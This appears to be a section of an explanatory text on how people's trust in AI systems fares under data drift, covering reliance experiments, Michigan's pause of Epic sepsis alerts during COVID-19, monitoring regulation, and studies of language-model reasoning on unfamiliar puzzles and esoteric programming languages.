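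These explanations could help people return to a system after a repair, but they could also lead people to trust one that is still faulty. The assistant in these experiments was right 64% to 71% of the time, and its reliability did not change. A developer can't tell from a low trust rating alone whether users are too cautious or have correctly noticed a fault. Srinivasan and Thomason also had to ask users for their ratings, because they could not accurately predict low or high trust from users' behaviour.

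## People advised on cases unlike the training data

People in the betting game had almost no information except the system's stated confidence, whereas people at work can usually see the case itself. A loan officer who mostly deals with salaried employees will notice an application from someone who earns a living by streaming video games, and might guess that the model's training data also included few such people. Relying on the model less for that applicant would be sensible.

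People seem to rely on a model more for cases unlike its training data. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) examined how people rely on a model under covariate shift and, according to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), found this pattern even though the model performed worse on those cases.

One possible reason is that cases unfamiliar to the model are often unfamiliar to the user too. Suppose the model is right on 90% of ordinary applications and 55% of unusual ones, while the officer alone would be right on 80% and 70%. The officer should follow the model on ordinary applications and their own judgement on unusual ones. But the officer feels less sure about the unusual ones, and if they go by that feeling, they will defer to the model on the cases where it is less accurate than they are.

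*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* also describes experiments in which people predicted reoffending and professions with an AI's help. The researchers suggested that a person and an AI together are more likely to outperform either one alone when cases are unfamiliar, because the AI is less accurate on them. If so, the unfamiliar cases, on which people defer to the AI most, are also the ones where their own judgement could help most.

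### Judging a model by how often it agrees

Prompt feedback could correct this habit, but a bank finds out late whether a loan is repaid and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people decide whether to rely on a model when they have little such feedback.

In the first experiment, 301 people recruited online read about real speed dates and predicted whether one of the two daters wanted to meet the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. They never learned whether they or the model was right. Most people feel sure about the first 20 cases but not about the last ten.

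Each person received advice from one of three models, which gave the same answer as most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 cases. All three models were right on 14 of the 20, as was the majority. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes. The model that agreed least differed from the majority on 12 cases, avoiding its six mistakes but making six others.

The three models made identical predictions on the last ten cases, but people followed a model more often, even when it was wrong, if it had agreed with them more before. They switched to the model's answer about half a standard deviation more often with the model that had agreed with them most than with the one that had agreed least. They relied least on the model that had been right on every case that most people got wrong, although it could have helped them most as a second opinion.

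Using agreement this way isn't foolish. If a user is right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and their mistakes are unrelated, then on yes-or-no questions

$$\text{agreement}=hm+(1-h)(1-m)$$

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate model on 74% of cases. If the user treats their own answers as the truth, they will therefore underestimate the model's accuracy at 74%. But a better model would agree with the user more often, so the user would still rank models correctly.

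Users who judge a model by how often it agrees with them can overestimate its accuracy when its mistakes are related to their own. If the model makes all of the user's mistakes and some of its own, with both right on 80% of cases and both wrong on 10%, they agree on 90%. The model then seems 16 points more accurate than it would if the mistakes were unrelated, even though it gets the same number of answers right.

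### When user and model share an outdated assumption

Drift makes an experienced user and a model likely to make the same mistakes, because both have often learned from cases from the same years. Suppose 60 loan applicants work at a town's largest factory. The loan officer is sure they will repay, and the model predicts the same with high confidence, because 95% of the factory's workers used to. If the factory then starts laying people off and only 36 of the 60 will repay, the officer and the model are both wrong about the other 24.

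The bank also tests an updated model that accounts for the layoffs. It predicts that 20 of the workers will default, and 18 of them do. Of the 40 it predicts will repay, 34 do. The officer still expects all 60 to repay.

| | Outdated model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the officer | 60 of 60 (100%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Is right | 36 of 60 (60%) | 52 of 60 (87%) |

An officer who judges models by how often they agree with the officer will prefer the wrong model. The officer also wouldn't have noticed the old model getting worse, because it agreed with the officer 100% of the time both before and after the layoffs, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 60%. If the officer hears about the layoffs before the bank retrains the model, the officer will start to disagree with it and will be right to trust it less.

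Users who feel inexperienced may not react even when they disagree with a model. In a third experiment, Lu and Yin varied whether people felt sure about the cases on which they agreed with the model and those on which they disagreed. Confident disagreement lowered people's reliance on the model if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it, but made no significant difference if they had mostly been unsure when they agreed. This finding is weaker than the first because the researchers left out 94 of the 402 participants to equalise how often each group had agreed with the model, and selecting people by what they did during an experiment can undo the benefit of assigning them at random.

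### Accuracy stated at launch and observed in use

A single accuracy figure can outweigh people's earlier agreement with a model in deciding how much they rely on it. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. That figure affected how much they then relied on the model, while how often they had agreed with it earlier had no significant overall effect.

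Most users, however, get their accuracy figure from a test done before launch. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how long such a figure influences people in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They gave each of 1,994 people 40 speed-dating cases. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Halfway through, everyone learned that it had been right on 80% of the cases so far.

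People trusted the model more if its stated accuracy was higher. This effect shrank but did not disappear after they saw that the observed accuracy was 80%. Paying people ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference. In a second experiment, where the observed accuracy was either 55% or 100%, the stated accuracy still mattered after people saw 100%, but it had at most a very small effect after they saw 55%.

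People can reasonably give the launch figure some weight as long as the cases have not changed. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so an observed 80% on 20 cases hardly disproves a claim of 90%. After drift, though, the launch figure describes a different set of cases. A drop to 55% is obvious enough for people to discard the launch figure, but after a drop from 90% to 80%, which is closer to ordinary drift, they could still rely partly on it.

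Yin and colleagues also found that people seemed to compare the model's observed accuracy with their own and to trust it more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A flattering accuracy figure at launch may therefore lead users to rely on the model too much at first and, once disappointed, to reject it even though it is still more accurate than they are.

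In both sets of experiments, the researchers already knew the answers, so they could calculate the model's accuracy immediately. An organisation that learns outcomes late would have to pay someone to check a sample of recent cases.

### Practice at finding the model's mistakes

Another approach is to train users to be critical before they start. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. An AI that was right on 80% of the reviews gave its answer and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most.

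Three of the four groups also did a debugging exercise with eight reviews, which the researchers hoped would teach people when to believe the AI. For each review, participants decided whether the AI was right, corrected any highlighting they thought was misleading, and then saw the correct answer. Each of the three groups saw the reviews in a different order, in case first impressions mattered.

People instead relied on the AI less, and got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They also underestimated its accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that meeting the AI's weaknesses early may have caused this. The exercise also made those weaknesses look more common than they were, because the AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews but on only two in every ten afterwards. The researchers had chosen the 50% rate to encourage a critical attitude without giving away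 the AI's real accuracy.

If drift really had reduced the AI's accuracy to 50%, the same drop in reliance would have been an improvement. General scepticism helps only when the system is inaccurate enough to justify it. A practice set drawn from recent cases, in which the AI errs about as often as it now does in use, would at least avoid teaching people the wrong error rate.

### Marking the unfamiliar cases

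Scepticism is more useful when people apply it to particular cases. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Some cases resembled the training data and others were outliers, on which the AI may make larger errors. People should adjust the predictions for outliers more, but they adjusted both kinds by too similar an amount.

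Suppose an AI's sales forecasts are 2 units too low for ordinary products and 20 too low for unusual ones. Someone who sees only one kind of product can learn to add the right amount. Someone who sees equal numbers of both and adds the average, 11, to every forecast will always be off by 9. In the first experiment, people who saw a mixture ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind. This resembles the betting game, in which distrust of one type of question spread to another.

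The researchers then added a warning to outliers, an endorsement to ordinary cases, or both. The warning reduced people's distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. In a third experiment, warnings and endorsements still worked when some cases fell only slightly outside the range of the training data.

These are the most encouraging results of any intervention, although the problem did not go away. If people in the second experiment started out as badly as those in the first, halving their distance would still leave them roughly 25% to 40% further out than people who saw only one kind of case. The task also suits the remedy, since people were correcting a bias. With real outliers, a user may know that the AI is unreliable but not whether its forecast is too high or too low.

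A more serious limitation is that these labels depend only on the inputs, so they work for covariate shift but not for concept drift. In the bank's case of concept drift, a program that compares inputs with the training data would endorse all the outdated 20% forecasts for short credit histories. These endorsements would be worse than no label, because they would give the officer another reason to believe a wrong number.

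### Telling people about a model's limitations

Organisations more often describe a system's limitations once, when they introduce it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested several introductions on 418 people in the UK. Each person then looked at 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a heat map of the areas that influenced that score, and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the training data. For one image, the melanoma score was 98 but the reliability score was 11.

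One group saw no example predictions in its introduction. Three other groups saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also received what was in effect a warning about covariate shift, that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's output.

Only the fifth introduction reliably affected how closely people's trust matched the AI's performance, and only in their ratings of individual predictions. People given that introduction were no better calibrated than anyone else in their overall trust in the system. The researchers had made five sets of 15 images, and which set a person happened to see explained much more of the variation than which introduction they were given.

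Trust calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but people had little to learn from because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. People could hardly distinguish between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy, so the three ratings may all reflect one general impression. The study also measured ratings rather than decisions, so it does not show whether any of this would change what someone did about a suspicious mole.

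### Correcting trust during use

A system could also watch for misplaced trust and intervene when it appears. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that attempts this for hiring, financial and legal questions. It keeps two running scores between 0 and 1, one for how far the user trusts the system (H) and one for how trustworthy the system is (M), and compares them:

$$\Delta_t=H_t-M_t$$

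If the gap is above a set threshold, the program classes the user as over-trusting, displays a warning and sends the language model an instruction. If the gap is equally far below zero, the program classes the user as under-trusting. About 85% of the user's score depends on whether they accept the chatbot's answers, and the rest depends on their own ratings. The system's score depends on an observer's record of what is good or bad about each exchange and how serious it is.

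The program's rules prescribe an explanation for over-trust, but in the logs the action that narrowed the gap was correcting the chatbot's output, which did so in all six cases where it occurred. Six cases is a very small sample, and an action that works only two times in three would still have about a 9% chance of succeeding in all six. The cases also come from only 15 sessions with 144 steps in total, and Ding and colleagues set out to examine how the prototype behaved, not to measure the effect of each remedy.

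The gap can also narrow while the user's trust stays the same. Suppose the user's trust is 0.8 and the system's score is 0.5. Correcting a faulty answer might raise the score to 0.65, which would halve the gap. The user benefits from the corrected answer but has not learned when to doubt the next one.

Another weakness is that the program's score starts from a general benchmark result instead of evidence about the task in hand. If the benchmark score is 0.85 but the chatbot deserves only 0.6 on local employment law, a user whose trust is 0.8 appears well calibrated. This is the same mistake people make when they rely on the accuracy stated at launch. The researchers also found that setting stricter thresholds for riskier situations did not make the program's interventions match the risk.

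### What a warning has to specify

The loan example from the start of this section shows how much the wording of a warning could matter. Of 1,000 applications, 800 are ordinary and 200 are unusual. The model is right on 90% of the ordinary applications and 55% of the unusual ones, while the loan officer is right on 80% and 70%.

| What the officer does | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
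| Follows the model every time | 830 |
| Ignores the model every time | 780 |
| Ignores it on a random half of applications | 805 |
| Ignores it only on unusual applications | 860 |

A notice that "the model may be less accurate on new data" could easily produce the result in the third row, which is worse than giving no warning. Achieving the result in the fourth row requires a warning that identifies the unusual applications on the screen when the decision is made. Leaving the other 800 unmarked may not be enough, since endorsements of ordinary cases helped people even without warnings.

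The warning also has to give the model's accuracy on the marked cases, because a model can still be reliable on unfamiliar cases. If the model were right on 75% of unusual applications, it would still be more accurate than the officer, who would make ten fewer correct decisions by ignoring it on those applications. Users need some idea of their own accuracy to make this comparison. If the program marks too many cases, they will learn to ignore its warnings.

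An organisation could instead decide in advance which kinds of case the model may handle alone, as in the content-moderation study *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. The researchers expected these to be harder for people to identify in unfamiliar data, where a model is more likely to rely on accidental patterns.

A useful warning about concept drift has to come from recent outcomes. The bank might write: "Since March, about 40% of borrowers with short credit histories have defaulted. The model still predicts 20%. Its forecasts for long histories remain accurate." This identifies the affected applicants, the size and direction of the error, and the forecasts that are still safe to use. The bank must withdraw the warning and tell its officers as soon as it has corrected the model, or they may go on doubling forecasts that are already right.

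## Hospital sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

A hospital may have to decide whether to keep using a model before anyone has checked the model's latest predictions. The University of Michigan's hospital made such a decision in April 2020, when it paused its sepsis alerts a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment improves survival, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are also common in other illnesses, as the infectious-disease centre CIDRAP notes in *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

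Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, like EuroSCORE, and its inputs include demographic, laboratory and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, then head of the university hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, explains that the score is the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold, which was 6 at Michigan and 5 or 6 at many other hospitals.

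Even if the scores were well calibrated, a patient with a score of 6 would have only a 6% chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, so nearly all alerts near the threshold would be false. Hospitals accept this because missing a case of sepsis is much worse than checking a patient who doesn't have it.

Epic's sepsis model was weak before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it produced alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

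Part of the disagreement with Epic was about timing. Epic had dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after that moment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, which found that the model looked accurate if the test included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when their doctors already suspected it.

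### The pause in April 2020

As COVID-19 patients arrived, Michigan's nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 to find out whether alerts had really risen at Michigan and whether they had also risen elsewhere. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

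| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. But sepsis alerts per day rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. A nurse with five typical patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to one a day. The larger hospitals generally had an increase, while the smaller ones varied.

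*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of staff to pay less attention to alerts when there are too many, especially if most are false. It becomes under-reliance when a nurse starts to dismiss correct alerts along with false ones. Wong and colleagues did not measure fatigue, but their count of alerts confirms that the nurses were right about the volume.

### Sicker patients or a failing model

Cancelled operations explain some of the rise. People who come in for planned surgery are usually healthier than other patients, so sending them home raises the share of patients with alerts. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, a rate of 14%. The 410 extra alerts a day must have come from changes in the patients who remained or arrived.

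These patients may have been sicker. More than a quarter of the patients in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died. If the model correctly gave higher scores to people at higher risk, the change was covariate shift, and the extra alerts were as justified as the earlier ones.

Alternatively, the relationship between symptoms and bacterial sepsis may have changed, which would be concept drift. A fever that had once suggested a bacterial infection might now be a symptom of COVID-19, so a patient with a given set of symptoms would be less likely to have bacterial sepsis than before. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so doctors who prescribed antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution would presumably have raised those patients' scores.

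The number of alerts is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 114 of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic, or 12%, were correct. That share would have fallen to 8% if all 410 extra daily alerts were false, but risen to 23% if half of them were correct. In both cases, the 24 hospitals would have had a total of 1,363 alerts a day. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy.

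In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) state more definitely that Michigan had to deactivate the model because of "spurious alerting", and that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh was an author of both publications. The report of the alert counts, published four months after the letter, states only that such a change could have caused the increase, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

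Other studies make a loss of accuracy plausible. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A sudden change in the kinds of patients at one hospital could have a similar effect. Sepsis models can also go out of date without a pandemic. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models for four intensive-care predictions on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients up to 2019. The sepsis model's AUC fell the most, by 0.09. This meant missing roughly one more case of sepsis per 100 patients, about 11 of whom would develop it.

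Michigan could have settled the question by having doctors review the records of a random sample of patients with alerts, but the sample would have had to be large. If about 12% of alerts were right, a sample of 100 would give a margin of error of around six percentage points, too wide to tell 12% from 8%. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 1,000 reviews, a heavy workload for doctors during a pandemic.

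The reviewers would also have had to agree on what counted as a correct alert. COVID-19 can itself cause organ failure, but Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed many of their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. An alert could correctly identify a patient in danger and still prompt the wrong treatment.

### How clinicians can notice a shift

Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their judgement, and to ask often whether anything about their practice is unusual or has recently changed. Their checklist covers changes in technology, patients and settings, and behaviour. For each kind of change, it lists what frontline staff should report and what a hospital's AI committee should monitor.

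Some of these changes are hard to spot at the bedside. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for intensive-care patients whose predictions suddenly got worse when a hospital switched record-keeping software, because the new program stored the same measurements slightly differently. It also cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order was more useful for prediction than the result. If a hospital starts ordering such a test for everyone, risk scores can rise even though nobody is sicker. A nurse would see only the scores, so the committee has to hear about such changes from the staff who make them.

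Clinical judgement is also better at detecting excess alerts than missing ones, because each alert interrupts a nurse. At Michigan, the model had been missing two-thirds of sepsis cases before the pandemic, and it took a retrospective study to measure this. If drift had reduced the number of alerts instead of raising it, the nurses might well have welcomed the change.

### A second version with a different scale

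In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from many small decision trees, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. The new version ranked patients better than the original in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

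To compare the four systems, they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

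The last row looks worse than the one above it because each patient gets a new score every 15 minutes. A patient who develops sepsis on the fifth day counts as one correctly flagged encounter, but any alerts on the first day count as false when the task is to predict sepsis within 12 hours.

A doctor who moves from Emory to Michigan can't interpret the scores the same way. At these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but be well below the alert level at Emory. A patient flagged at Emory is also about twice as likely to have sepsis as one flagged at Michigan, so doctors should trust the alerts to different degrees. Fine-tuning adds to the problem because each of the four health systems was in effect using a slightly different model under the same name.

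A change of model version causes the same difficulty for staff who stay at the same hospital. A score of 6 from the original model was supposed to mean a 6% chance of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the new score is not a probability. A nurse at Emory who read 37 as a 37% chance would trust the score too much, because only 25% of the patients who reached at least that score had sepsis. Staff need to know what share of patients with a given score develop sepsis in their own hospital, and someone has to update that figure when the model or the patients change.

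### Why muting alerts can backfire

Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this for the new version. They found that an eight-hour mute would substantially reduce the number of alerts, though it would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

Tuttle and colleagues found that the new version performed much worse when tested hour by hour, as staff would use it. They studied 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where it was running without showing its scores to staff. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. But staff have to respond to a score when it appears, before they know whether it will be the patient's highest. When the researchers checked each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was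 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, little better than chance.

They suggest that this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on. For example, if a patient's score passes the threshold at 8 a.m. and sepsis begins at 5 p.m., the first alert counts as false because it is nine hours early. The software then mutes every alert until 4 p.m., including those that would have been correct.

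The 0.53 figure may overstate the harm, because a nurse who remembered the 8 a.m. alert might have watched that patient more closely. The hospitals were also using a version that nobody had fine-tuned on their patients. Still, a hospital that mutes alerts should test the model with muting on, since its staff will use it that way.

### What a hospital can watch before it knows the outcomes

Both the number of alerts and the share of patients with an alert are available the same day. In the 24-hospital data, the share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, then rose to 10.6% in the week beginning seven days after that case. The number of alerts was still within its earlier range that week, because there were fewer patients, and didn't leave it until the following week. A hospital that tracked the share could therefore have started to investigate before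 the nurses were overwhelmed, although figures from a single hospital fluctuate more than combined figures from 24.

Hospitals can also track the distribution of scores, missing or late laboratory results, and complaints from staff. These do not measure accuracy, which hospitals cannot estimate without knowing which patients had sepsis or making further assumptions. The share of false alerts can grow even while the alert rate stays steady.

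Outcomes can't reliably show whether an alert was correct either, because alerts influence outcomes, just as warnings from a risk score alter the data for retraining it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn of this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. It can make a correct alert look false. It could also make a false alert look correct, because Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt both. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

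### Who can switch the alerts off

At Michigan, the nurses reported the problem and the hospital's AI committee decided to stop the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this division of work. They also want committees to make reporting easy and to tell the person who raised a concern about the outcome. For an unexpected event such as a new disease, their checklist includes temporary deactivation and retraining as possible remedies, depending on the cause.

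The case for a pause depends on how much the alerts helped patients. In the 2018–2019 data, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about four of the roughly 150 patients with an alert each week. By this rough calculation, switching the model off in normal times would have meant losing at most four chances a week to treat someone sooner. Because nurses' time had become much scarcer, the committee could therefore justify a pause without proving that the model had got worse. The decision would have been harder with a more accurate model.

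The pause was temporary, although the letter says the hospital chose to "decommission" the model. Michigan was using the original version to trigger alerts again before it adopted the new one in late 2024.

### Monitoring duties in the United States and Europe

Hospitals could use the original model without a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. As of 2021, no formal system tracked the model's performance across hospitals either, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

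The current US guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. It explains which software a December 2016 law exempts from the rules for medical devices. Sepsis alerts are not exempt, and the FDA's March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device function. One reason is that people rely too much on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else.

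This guidance defines what counts as a device but does not specify how often anyone must check its accuracy. The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a gradual rise in false alerts may never cause an event that anyone recognises as reportable. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-authorised healthcare AI came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, from August 2026, states that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they use.

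The FDA cleared a newer sepsis alert system from the company Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). MedCity News (2026) reports that it was the first AI system for continuous sepsis monitoring to get 510(k) clearance, and that the company's preparations with the FDA covered monitoring after the product's release. The company's founder, Suchi Saria, co-wrote the 2021 letter.

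The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their products after they go on sale, according to *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but lawmakers have postponed them. The regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For AI in medical devices, the duties will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

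Some of the postponed duties fall on hospitals. Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it. If they have reason to think it puts people's health at risk, they must inform the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend its use. A European hospital in Michigan's position could then be legally required to pause the system, rather than leaving the decision to a committee.

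## Chatbots: unfamiliar questions and replaced versions

A chatbot takes questions on any subject, so some will be unlike anything in its training data. The company that runs it can also replace its model at any time. Either can make a user's past experience with the chatbot a poor guide to how reliable its next answer will be. A sepsis model, by contrast, does only one job, and the hospital knows when it installs a new one.

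Chatbots run on large language models, networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many newer models, called *reasoning models*, write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. These look like an explanation, and a user who can't check the answer may judge it by the steps.

### Written reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on artificial puzzles, so they knew everything the models had seen. Each puzzle consisted of a string of letters and two operations. "Code" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and "rotate" moves the first letter to the end. A model asked to code and then rotate APPL had to write the intermediate step NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

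The models solved every puzzle that used a combination of operations seen in training, but they got almost none completely right when the same operations were combined in new ways. A later test added a third operation, "reverse".

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code–rotate, rotate–code, rotate–rotate | Code–code | 100% | 0.01% |
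| Code–rotate | Rotate–code | 0% | 100% |
| Rotate–reverse | Reverse–rotate | 0% | 0% |

Shifting each letter of APPL forward 13 places gives NCCY, and doing so again gives APPL, because the alphabet has 26 letters. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models wrote the correct intermediate step, NCCY, but then followed the most similar puzzle in their training, which gives CCYN. A reader who checked only the written step would have found no error.

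The second row shows the opposite mismatch. The models coded first when they should have rotated first, but still got the right answer because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. The order does matter for reversing and rotating, and when the models got that order wrong, their answers were wrong too.

Models trained on strings of four letters got no strings of three or five letters right, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Meaningless symbols in the question also caused errors, and more symbols caused more errors.

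Some of these tests were impossible to pass. In the most extreme one, a model trained only on "rotate" had to apply "code", though nothing in its training data showed what "code" did. The tests of new combinations were fairer, because the models had been trained on each operation. The models also learned a new combination quickly once it made up about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples in further training, so anyone who knew about the weakness could easily repair it.

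Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. Leaving out a term for the size of the training sample, it is

$$\text{error on new questions}\le\text{error in training}+2B\,\Delta$$

where B is the highest possible penalty for one answer and Δ measures how much the two sets of data differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a wrong answer costs 1, the training error is zero and Δ is 0.1, at most 20% of the new answers can be wrong. But this is only an upper limit. A model could answer very different questions perfectly, and once Δ reaches 0.5, the formula allows every answer to be wrong. The case that reasoning is fragile therefore rests on the experiments, not the theorem.

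### Whether small models represent large ones

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, doubts that such puzzles reveal much about real reasoning models. He argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) is too small to reason at all, and that the puzzles require only a fixed series of steps, whereas a reasoning model can drop an approach that isn't working and start again. He adds that human experts often reason badly outside their own field too.

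Zhao and colleagues also trained larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned (further trained) two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles. Both existing models solved every combination they had practised, but the smaller got 8.5% of new combinations right and the larger 0.01%. These results address the point about size better than the point about reasoning, because fine-tuning taught the larger models the same narrow routine, and nobody tested whether they could solve a new puzzle after reading the rules in plain English.

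Tests from 2026 come closer to this. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems to solve in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones, which people invent as curiosities. One esoteric language has only eight commands, and another is written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks. The code-sharing site GitHub has at least 340 times as many projects in Python as in any of these five.

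The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2%, even when models had the documentation, error messages and up to five attempts. Adding three worked examples to the documentation raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. These languages are also designed to be hard, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap.

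The gap nearly vanished for the best model once it had better tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested models as agents that could write files, run code and check their own solutions. Vaughan's *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that, with these tools, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four esoteric languages, while Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. The strongest agents wrote programs in a familiar language that generated the unfamiliar code. Written advice to do the same barely helped weaker agents. Working helper code helped mid-level agents but not the weakest.

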